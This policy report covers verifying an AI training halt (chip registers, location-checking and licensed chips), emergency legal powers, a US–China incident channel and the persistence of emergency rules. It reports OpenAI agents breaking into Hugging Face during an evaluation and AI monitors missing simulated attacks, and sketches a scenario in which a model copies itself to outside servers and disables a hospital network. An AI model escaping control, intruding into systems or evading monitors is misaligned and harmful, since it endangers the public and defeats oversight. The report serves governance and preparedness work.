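Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to make sure the chips stay there. Under MIRI's plan, large data centres would stay where they are, monitored by cameras, seals and inspectors. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100s would move them to secure sites and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The IAEA does similar work with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

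Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of consolidation as medium. The 100-day target for moving small clusters is optimistic because, as Scher and colleagues note, governments might first have to build more data centre space. Governments might also dislike consolidation. MIRI counts it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable, but a country that feared an attack on its data centres would see that as a reason to keep its chips scattered.

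A cheat could evade the rule by spreading a training run over many small sites. At the speeds above, 20 sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10^25 operations in a year, ignoring losses from slow connections. The chips would have cost about $10 million in 2025. The draft treaty counts machines that train a model together as one cluster, wherever they are, but an inspector who visited one site would see only a small group of chips that would be legal on its own.

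Connections between distant sites used to be too slow for training one model across them. Ansari reports that startups have now trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, so the method does not yet make a halt unenforceable, but it is improving quickly.

### Checking what a cluster is doing

Switching the chips off and monitoring their power use is the most reliable check, but it would also stop permitted uses, including chatbots and medical software that run on existing models. To let those continue, inspectors need to distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model.

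Some methods work without any change to the chips. Chips that train a model together exchange much more data than chips that answer users' questions, so inspectors could install network cables that are too slow for training. They could also measure power use and network traffic from outside. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs when the operator cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Electricity data alone reveals little about smaller training runs. The open model BLOOM used an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use electricity on a similar scale.

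A more demanding method is to repeat part of the declared work. The developer regularly saves copies of the model during training and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each one, which would reveal any later change. The inspector then picks two consecutive copies, reruns the training between them on a computer that both sides trust, and compares the results. This could show that a run happened as declared without publishing the model. It does not cover chips the developer never declared, and Ansari thinks the method needs years of research before a treaty could rely on it.

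Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing model is not doing AI research. A model that designs better training methods looks from the outside like one that writes ordinary software. Amodei's waiting period for new models would have the same problem, because somebody would have to check what each model was working on.

### Chips that report their location or need a licence

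Many of these checks would be easier if the chips performed them. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. This is still a proposal, although some of the parts exist.

The simplest version checks location. A server at a known place sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, half the round trip. Ansari cites researchers who estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the software would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A smuggler could still defeat the check by extracting the key and answering from a device in a permitted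 country.

Licensing goes further, because the chip would slow down or stop unless an authority kept renewing its permission. One design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, so that a cheat would have to disable them all. By its designer's estimate, 10,000 of them would use less than 1 per cent of the transistors on an H100. Another design puts the chip in a case with a second processor, which records what the chip does and destroys its own secret keys if anyone opens the case.

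Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that a robust system would take two to five years to develop. They think governments could then adapt existing chips within one or two years if they already knew where the chips were, while waiting for new chips to replace the old ones might take four years. This is a reason to start a chip register long before anyone agrees to a halt.

The security risks are large. Anyone who stole the keys that issue licences could shut down a rival's computers or let a forbidden project continue. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in comparable secure hardware, including Intel's SGX, and current chips were not designed to resist a government with the chips in its own laboratory. Ansari argues for a more modest standard, under which inspectors could see that somebody had tampered with a chip, as they can with an IAEA seal.

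A chip that reports its location and computations could also reveal trade secrets or military work. Many states would refuse to let a foreign government disable their chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected hidden controls in its H20 chip, and the company replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. Some designs would require several governments to agree before chips are disabled, but nobody has worked out in detail how they would share that power.

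### Overseeing research

To enforce the draft treaty's restrictions on research, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and track where specialists work. Barnett and colleagues rate readiness as high for tracking people, and medium for deciding which research to prohibit and for monitoring researchers' computers.

Inspectors would learn who had moved to a suspicious employer and whatever colleagues were willing to tell them, but research on a prohibited method leaves far less evidence than a data centre does. A researcher could test the method on a model too small to be reported under the draft, and the experiment would look like a student's project. Inspectors might notice only later, when somebody used the method in a larger, monitored run.

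Governments have some experience restricting nuclear and chemical research, but those fields have fewer harmless uses and fewer amateurs than AI research. Monitoring AI researchers' computers would also be the most intrusive part of the regime. This monitoring has no obvious completion date, because inspectors could never be sure they had found all the prohibited work.

### A halt agreed on day 1

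Suppose the United States, China and most other countries agree to MIRI's cap on day 1, either with no preparation or after two years of tracking clusters above 1,000 H100s, training inspectors, installing cameras at large sites and funding work on built-in checks. The prepared case mainly follows the timetable of Scher and colleagues, while the unprepared case is a rough estimate.

| Time after agreement | What inspectors could check without preparation | What inspectors could check after two years of preparation |
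|---|---|---|
| One month | Where the largest data centres are, and whether they are switched off | All known clusters above 1,000 H100s, with cameras and traffic limits at the largest |
| Six months | Registers of large sites, and some sales records for smaller ones | Known clusters above 100 H100s, with those below 1,000 moved to secure sites, and the output of chip plants |
| Two years | Most clusters above 100 H100s, with built-in checks only just developed at best | Known clusters down to 16 H100s, with built-in checks on some chips if development went quickly |

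The first month matters most. Without preparation, intelligence agencies could probably still find the largest data centres within days or weeks, but inspectors would arrive with no agreed right to examine them and no equipment for telling training from inference. Governments would have to switch off the chips or trust each other. Switching them off would cut off every business that used them, creating strong pressure to turn them back on. With preparation, most services could continue, because cameras and slow network connections would already be in place at the sites that hold most of the chips.

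The Department of Homeland Security took three months to open even with existing staff, so an inspectorate starting from nothing could easily take longer than the table suggests. The prepared timetable is also untested. Koopmanschap and Barten examined only technical feasibility and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may cause problems sooner. Even after two years of preparation and two years of inspections, neither government could rule out a secret project in the other's country.

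### What companies and governments are building

Companies are mostly working on ways to stop their own systems. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the system would have warned its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. It missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught eight in all ten. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs.

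These tools could help in the first hours of an emergency, but they do not let one government check what another is doing. Export controls have brought governments closer to being able to do so. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate that May, proposed requiring them on exported chips. Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays. None of these projects was meant to verify a halt, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export checks as a trial for later AI agreements. It recommends video inspections of data centres and remote tours in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go.

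Verification would be useful even if no halt followed. The EU AI Act relies on developers to report how much computing they used, and Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking such figures. A chip register would help regulators check them, customs officers trace smuggled chips, and officials identify which building to call if a dangerous system were running there. These uses support MIRI's case for building the infrastructure early.

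A government that opposes a halt still has good reasons to pay for chip registers and location checks, but it has much less reason to move privately owned chips into monitored buildings and hardly any to track thousands of researchers. Without the last two measures, small clusters and new algorithms would remain the easiest ways to evade a halt.

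## Powers, bodies and plans for the first weeks after an incident

If a serious incident happened soon, almost none of this equipment would be ready. In the first weeks, officials would have to rely on existing laws, staffed agencies and any plans already written. They could collect reports, take some products off the market and warn other governments, but they would have no clear way to stop frontier training across the industry.

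### What the law already allows

The European Commission has the strongest powers aimed specifically at advanced models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and ask for access to the source code. If a test raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a company to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

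These powers cover products, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore take a dangerous model off sale in Europe, but could not order the developer to stop training the next one. It must also normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure, which would use up the first two weeks, though it can act sooner in urgent cases. Officials should already have a list of companies to call on the first day, because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations of training, or of knowing that it will.

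American state laws mainly require companies to report incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these duties. California's SB 53 usually gives companies fifteen days to report, but only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies less reason to delay.

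California would hear about a danger sooner under the 24-hour rule, which Zhang and colleagues think would let the state mount a rapid emergency response. But SB 53 gives the state no power to shut down a model. The closest thing to a trigger in the law is the safety framework that large developers must write, publish and follow. If a company had promised in its framework to stop at a certain danger level and carried on, the state could seek a penalty, but it could not do so on that ground if the company had never made the promise.

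Federal officials would have to adapt general powers. The FBI can ask a judge for permission to act on infected computers, as it did in 2021, when it removed hackers' access tools from hundreds of machines running Microsoft's email software. The Commerce Department can restrict exports almost overnight. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that sales of its most advanced AI chips to China needed a licence, effective immediately. A similar order could cut off foreign buyers, but it would not reach an American company training a model in the United States.

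A more recent American example is the suspension of access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Suspending access is much narrower than a halt, because the developer can go on training. Its value as a precedent depends on its legal basis. Officials could quickly repeat a measure based on export controls, but only against foreign users, and another company could refuse a measure that depended on its consent. No federal statute clearly allows a president to order every American developer to stop training. A president could try general emergency laws, but companies would probably sue, and powers that broad are easy to abuse.

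### Triggers and standing bodies

Chatham House researchers recommend that governments prepare emergency powers in advance, to take effect automatically when specified conditions occur. Officials could then demand data from companies at short notice, temporarily restrict the operation of AI systems and open international channels. Courts would limit these powers, and strict transparency rules would let the public see how officials had used them.

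With an automatic trigger, a minister does not have to decide, on little evidence, whether an emergency has begun. But the trigger works only if people can tell whether its condition has been met. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether somebody has crossed it, can block action. AI companies already publish danger thresholds, but these differ substantially and outsiders cannot reliably check them. An observable event, such as a model running outside its developer's control for 24 hours, would make a better trigger than a capability, such as a model being able to escape, because it leaves less to argue about.

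Governments would also need technical advice, and Chatham House proposes getting it from the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up since 2023 to test advanced models. The institutes already test models together and have access agreements with leading developers. To be useful in a crisis, they would need a formal role, staff who work close to political leaders, and reliable funding. Governments would also have to settle rivalries between the institutes and other agencies that expect to be in charge, which is easier before an emergency than during one.

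The institutes could also form rapid-response teams, like those the World Health Organization sends to outbreaks. Chatham House would begin with countries that already share intelligence, such as the Five Eyes (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). This is practical, but it leaves out China, which has many of the leading developers outside the United States. A team from the United States and its allies could identify the cause of an incident and still fail to convince the Chinese government.

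Some existing bodies could widen their work without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

Chatham House therefore emphasises joint attribution, in which several governments investigate together and publicly name a cause. Britain and the EU did this in December 2024 when they blamed Russia for a cyber threat. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is the example to avoid. Attribution would be especially hard with AI because companies hold most of the records of what their models did. As a stopgap, the researchers suggest that outsiders watch the public behaviour of AI systems for unusual patterns, much as financial regulators monitor a market before they inspect a firm. This would miss a model that a company used only internally.

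### China's emergency guidance

China already has an emergency system that AI can fit into. Zhang and colleagues describe four phases in its Emergency Response Law: preparing, watching for warning signs, responding, and rebuilding. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents for mass monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country should establish early warning and emergency response for AI.

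TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, gives more detailed instructions. Its September 2025 guidelines sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, then set out what a company should do in each phase. Companies should monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically and in real time, and assess their response after an incident. The guidelines cover model tampering and AI-generated cyberattacks, along with many lesser problems.

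Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures. TC260 has separately recognised loss of human control as a risk, but in a non-binding framework. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require frontier safety policies, in which a developer names dangerous capabilities, tests for them regularly and commits in advance to specific measures if a model reaches a threshold. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The policies would strengthen the first two phases, but officials responding to an escaped model would already be in the third.

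Chinese regulators could stop an AI product launch without a new law, a power Washington lacks. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Regulators can also suspend a service that seriously breaks the rules. Registration does not cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research, so China has the same gap as Europe.

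### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

Governments usually plan for the emergencies they consider most likely and most harmful, a method that has failed before. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as many did with COVID-19. Estimates of likelihood and harm are even less reliable for novel risks like those from advanced AI. Britain's national security assessment leaves out emerging risks beyond a two-year horizon or with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year.

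Mengesha and colleagues, who published their paper in August 2026, want governments to ask what they must be able to do across many different futures. Defence planners have long worked this way. The AI version has four steps:

1. Write scenarios for four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI and cyberattacks using AI. Three yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether somebody intended the harm, give eight combinations for each threat and 32 altogether.
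2. List what a government might need to do, always as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment".
3. Rate each capability in each scenario. Raters first decide whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. Choose a rule for setting priorities. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire. Another buys insurance against only the worst cases.

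The first step is meant to limit bias. When the United States drew up 15 national planning scenarios after 2001, 12 were about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism. Planners still use their judgement to choose the characteristics, but covering every combination makes that choice visible.

In a small trial, raters judged that governments could not use most capabilities in time without active preparation. Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis but seemed much less able to handle loss of control or concentration of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, raters considered 12 of the 13 capabilities they examined indispensable, so lacking any one of those 12 could make the whole response fail.

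The priorities depended on the rule used to set them. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule, because they help in many scenarios. But mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system was decisive in 32 per cent, the highest share for any capability. The measures needed only in the worst scenarios were all forms of containment, applied to computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. These are close to what an Off Switch would provide. A government that wants something useful in most emergencies will start with contact lists and exercises, and may never acquire the power to shut systems down unless it deliberately prepares for rare disasters.

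These results are provisional, and the researchers say they are not firmly committed to the specific ranking. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did most of the judging themselves. The trial is better evidence that a small team can do the exercise than that the answers are right.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

A government that detected an escaped AI system might need to tell a rival quickly that the escape was not an attack. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for such messages. The channel grew out of trade talks. The two sides held their first AI dialogue that month under their trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, chaired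 the dialogue.

The leaders confirmed the arrangement at their Washington summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. Each describes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's name for AI in general, not for AI that exceeds human ability. The dialogue's title therefore doesn't imply any agreement about superintelligence in the sense used by the Sanders–Casar bill or MIRI's treaty.

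The two governments describe the purpose of their AI dialogue differently. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He made no commitment to slow development. When a reporter suggested on 28 September that the channel reflected the narrower American approach, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He added that China was willing to keep talking to Washington.

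Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said it would be positive to have safeguards, at least minimal ones. When asked what these would be, he said the two leaders had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

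Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. If both sides confirm it, the agreement would go further than the understanding of November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would still not cover how powerful a model either country may build.

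The channel remains undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The governments then set the next round for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, suggested that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to regulation, and Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of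 globalist regulation" of the technology.

Putting the channel under the trade talks immediately gave it senior officials and regular meetings, but it also ties an emergency line to a dispute over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. Bessent's Treasury helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, officials might stop answering each other's calls when they need the line, so there is a good case for giving the channel its own staff and keeping it open whatever happens to the tariffs.

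### Plans held outside government

Advocates of a halt do not control any of these bodies, but they can decide in advance whom they will call and what they will ask for. Some of them talk of preparing for a "February 2020" moment, by analogy with COVID-19, when AI policy suddenly becomes the most important issue in politics. One advocate's checklist from early 2026 urges each AI policy organisation to pick the one to three crises it considers most likely, write specific tasks for each, update them twice a year and work backwards to find what it should already have done. Much of this preparation is getting to know officials and their staff, since strangers rarely get a meeting in an emergency.

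The advocate reports that some people found this kind of planning very helpful in responding to OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. This account is second-hand and doesn't describe what they did differently, and the response was much smaller than the one the checklist was meant for. The historical examples behind the checklist also show its dangers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials turned existing reports on intelligence reform into law, but some officials' older ideas about Iraq also went into effect. Another risk is a false alarm. An organisation that announces the decisive crisis too early may be ignored next time, and fear of this could make people wait too long.

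A related proposal is a playbook for the day after a disaster, so that advocates have an agreed answer when the public demands action. Its supporters worry about a law that restricts the sale of AI but lets training continue at full speed. They fear that outsiders would then see less of what the newest models can do, and that developers would have fewer chances to discover faults in practice before they built something far more dangerous. Others reply that any restriction on sales would reduce revenue, and with it the investment that pays for training. The size of that effect would depend largely on how long the restriction lasted. Investors might keep funding a company through a three-month sales ban if they expected it to end, while a ban of several years would probably cut spending. The European Commission's current powers cover sales, so a sales ban could be Europe's first response.

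Advocates have done less on crisis communication. One suggestion is to prepare explanations for particular readers, especially AI engineers, some of whom have become more worried after seeing incidents inside their own companies. Chatham House recommends exercises in which officials practise explaining an incident as a shared international threat. How an incident is explained matters because the obvious remedy may be unrelated to a halt. If a freely downloadable model let thousands of amateurs break into businesses, politicians would probably demand a ban on open models, or on Chinese ones, and treat the problem as ordinary cybercrime.

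### A sample first fortnight

Suppose Congress has passed no halt law, and Larkfield, the invented company from the domestic example, has finished training its successor model with 4 × 10^26 operations, above SB 53's threshold of 10^26. Before release, the model copies itself to rented servers in Virginia and Ireland and disables a hospital network, forcing surgeons to cancel procedures.

| Day | Step | Possible now? |
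|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larkfield shuts down the model on its own servers and cancels the passwords it used | Yes |
| 1 | Larkfield warns the authorities in California | Yes, the law requires it within 24 hours |
| 2 | Cloud companies disconnect the rented servers | Yes, if they cooperate; otherwise police need legal orders in two countries |
| 2 | Washington warns Beijing that the model is loose | Partly: the governments agreed on a channel but have published no thresholds or contacts |
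| 3 | Government specialists test a copy of the model | In the United States, only if Larkfield agrees |
| 4 | The European Commission demands information | Yes for the model Larkfield sells in Europe, doubtful for the unreleased one |
| 6 | Several governments jointly explain the cause | Possible, but no standing team exists and Larkfield holds most of the evidence |
| 8 | Larkfield's competitors pause their own training | Yes, if each decides to; an agreement among them could raise antitrust problems |
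| 10 | Advocates give congressional staff a draft halt law | Yes, if the draft is ready |
| 12 | The president orders all American developers to stop training | No clear legal power |
| 14 | The United States and China check that the other has stopped | No |

The incident channel could matter most on the second day. Chinese security services might notice the model attacking Chinese computers from American servers and mistake this for a deliberate operation. A prompt warning from Washington would help only if they believed it, and it would be more convincing if it included technical details that let Chinese engineers recognise and block the model. The two governments could agree on a format for those details now, without agreeing on anything else about AI.

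Officials could also solve the day 8 antitrust problem in advance. Competitors that agree with each other to stop work may break the law, so their lawyers would tell them to wait for reassurance. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer companies' antitrust questions about joint work on COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The same promise for an AI emergency would let companies get an answer within the fortnight.

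Congress could in principle fill the gap on day 12. In 2001 it authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September, but that text was a single page and left the details to the president. A draft for the first fortnight would have to be much shorter than the Sanders–Casar bill. It could, for example, order named companies to stop training above a compute threshold for 90 days and have an existing agency enforce the order. That would give legislators time to debate the longer law while engineers looked for the remaining copies of the model.

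## How hurried measures become lasting bad rules, and what limits this

A one-page law ordering a 90-day stop to AI training might pass within two weeks of a disaster because few legislators would have time to object. The haste could also make its mistakes last, because they might go unnoticed until officials and companies had begun to rely on the law. Opponents of a halt expect emergency rules to outlast the emergency in this way. Some supporters also worry that a crisis could leave behind a bad rule instead of the one they wanted.

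### Why emergency rules persist

Legislators normally find mistakes in a bill through committee hearings, published drafts and complaints from the people it would affect, but in an emergency they skip much of this. Officials and interest groups also present proposals that failed earlier as answers to the new problem. Supporters of preparing an AI halt in advance rely on the same practice, so opponents may see a halt treaty drafted in 2025 as another old proposal presented as a response to the crisis.

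Once a rule is in force, an agency hires people to run it and companies buy the systems they need to comply. For some companies, the rule also keeps competitors out. The National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025), an opinion article against hasty state AI laws, adds that legislators protect their reputations by defending laws they voted for.

Repealing a rule also carries a political risk that keeping it does not. After a man tried to detonate explosives in his shoes on a flight in December 2001, American airport screeners began asking passengers to remove their shoes, and required it from 2006 until July 2025. An official who had ended the rule earlier would have taken the blame for any later shoe bomb, while voters rarely punished anyone for the queues.

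### The USA PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. The act widened the government's search and surveillance powers. The House Judiciary Committee had examined a bipartisan bill with some care and approved it 36 to 0, but House leaders replaced its text overnight, and the House passed the substitute on 12 October. Only one senator voted against the final bill.

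Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act let federal agents search a home or office and tell the owner later. The Senate had passed a similar provision in a 1999 methamphetamine bill, but the provision did not become law. The new version covered any federal crime, and agents mostly used it in drug cases. Federal court statistics for 2013 show about 11,000 requests for such searches or for extensions of the delay, 51 of them in terrorism cases.

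Congress did limit some of the other powers with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The clause, section 224, would have ended 16 sections of the act on 31 December 2005, but it did not cover section 213. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in March 2006. It gave new expiry dates to section 206, on wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and section 215, on court orders for business records. Between December 2009 and May 2011 Congress extended these two sections four more times without substantial changes.

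In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A special court had approved the collection about every 90 days since 2006, hearing only from the government. The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a terrorist threat to the United States. On 7 May 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme.

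The next expiry date was less than four weeks away. The two sections lapsed on 1 June, and the following day Congress renewed them in the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. The sections expired again on 15 March 2020, after the two chambers failed to agree on another renewal, though investigations already open could still use them. The sunset clause therefore ended two of 16 powers, more than 18 years after the law passed. The expiry dates led to little change until a leak and a court ruling gave legislators reasons to use them.

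### Germany's reactor moratorium

In 2002 Germany adopted a law to phase out nuclear power. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began, she announced a three-month moratorium on that extension, and state authorities ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. This left eight of Germany's 17 reactors out of use, including one that was already offline.

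None of the eight reactors restarted. The moratorium expired in June, but the operators left them off because a new law was coming. The Bundestag passed it on 30 June by 513 votes to 79. The law withdrew the operating rights of the eight and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

The courts did not rule on the moratorium until February 2013, when the highest administrative court in the state of Hesse found that the orders to shut down the two Biblis reactors had been unlawful. The state had not given their owner, RWE, a proper hearing and had not established the safety grounds that the Atomic Energy Act required. The Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand in December. By then the phase-out law had closed the reactors anyway, so RWE could only seek damages.

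The Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the law itself in December 2016. It upheld the phase-out but required compensation for some of the electricity the companies could no longer produce and for some of the investments they had made relying on the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

People still disagree about whether the phase-out was a bad rule. Critics point to the coal that Germany burned in place of nuclear power, while supporters value the end of accident risk and further nuclear waste. The idea was older than the emergency order, since the phase-out largely restored the plan of 2002. But it became hard to reverse once the operators had stopped ordering fuel and started preparing to dismantle the plants. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors running only until 15 April 2023.

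### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, for example by making a virus spread more easily. In 2011 it emerged that two teams had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets, and many scientists feared that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox. On 17 October that year the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals.

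The pause applied only to federal funding, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) exempted about half of the roughly 20 projects it had stopped. The government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, took advice from an expert board and published guidance in January 2017. On 19 December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a system for reviewing risky proposals before funding them, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day, after more than three years.

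The pause ended when its replacement was ready, but the replacement was weak. The department reviewed only a handful of projects in the first five years. It was supposed to review proposals for experiments that could "reasonably" be expected to create a more dangerous pathogen, but in 2023 Congress's audit office found that the policy did not explain how researchers should judge this. The government issued a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new funding pause until officials had replaced that policy too.

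### Who pays and who can object

The rule burdened a different group in each case. People did not know the government was collecting their records, while the agencies that used the powers could lobby to keep them. The virologists knew what they had lost, and the officials who funded them also wanted the work to resume. Although the German power companies had lawyers and influence, they faced a large majority that had wanted a phase-out for years, so they won money but could not keep the reactors. Three well-known cases cannot prove a general rule, but they suggest that restrictions on organised groups are easier to undo than powers used on people without their knowledge.

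The American response to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 fits this pattern. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that the White House created a voluntary testing process in early June. Less than two weeks later, the White House cut off access to Mythos worldwide and barred the public release of OpenAI's newest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

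*If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), a late-May opinion article in the Washington Examiner by Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute, predicted harsher rules with each more powerful model. The June restrictions fit that prediction, but their removal about two weeks later counted against it.

A halt on training would restrict some of the world's richest companies, and they would lobby against it from the first day. Advocates should therefore worry that these companies will get the halt repealed while the restrictions they find tolerable stay in place.

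### Bad rules an AI crisis could leave behind

One such restriction would limit the release of models but not their training. Lost sales might reduce investment in training, but each exemption for hospitals, banks or the armed forces would bring back revenue, and the law would still not limit training of the next model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that some of the most serious risks may come from models that companies use only internally, which a review before release would miss. The public might also believe that the government had dealt with the problem, which is a common reason for policy windows to close.

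Another is a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think this could become the default response. A government that vets a closed model can take its built-in safeguards into account, but attackers can remove such safeguards from an open model, so few open models might pass. Security agencies, which have little sympathy for open software, could then persuade political leaders that a clampdown was the only choice.

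A ban of this kind would do little about loss of control inside a company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in the company's own evaluation, and no rule on published weights would have stopped them. A ban could also prevent outside researchers from studying capable models in detail. It is still relevant to a halt, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how far models could spread before an Off Switch became infeasible.

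Rules can also protect established companies. Large firms can afford lawyers and test laboratories that new companies cannot. If officials approve AI models by unclear standards, good relations with the government may matter as much as safety. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect this was true of the process Mythos went through. The National Law Review article warns that established companies may promote model laws to protect their position. As an example of self-interested drafting, it cites a California law that lets record labels acquire and enforce people's rights over their own likeness.

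A halt could have the same effect, even if the leading companies opposed it. Suppose a law bans training above a threshold but lets companies keep selling stronger models they have already released. The company with the best model would no longer have to pay for a successor, and newcomers could not legally train an equal one until better methods made that possible below the threshold. After a few years, that company might lobby to keep the halt. Legislators could reduce its advantage by requiring the company to license its model to competitors on fair terms, though this would give more people access to the model.

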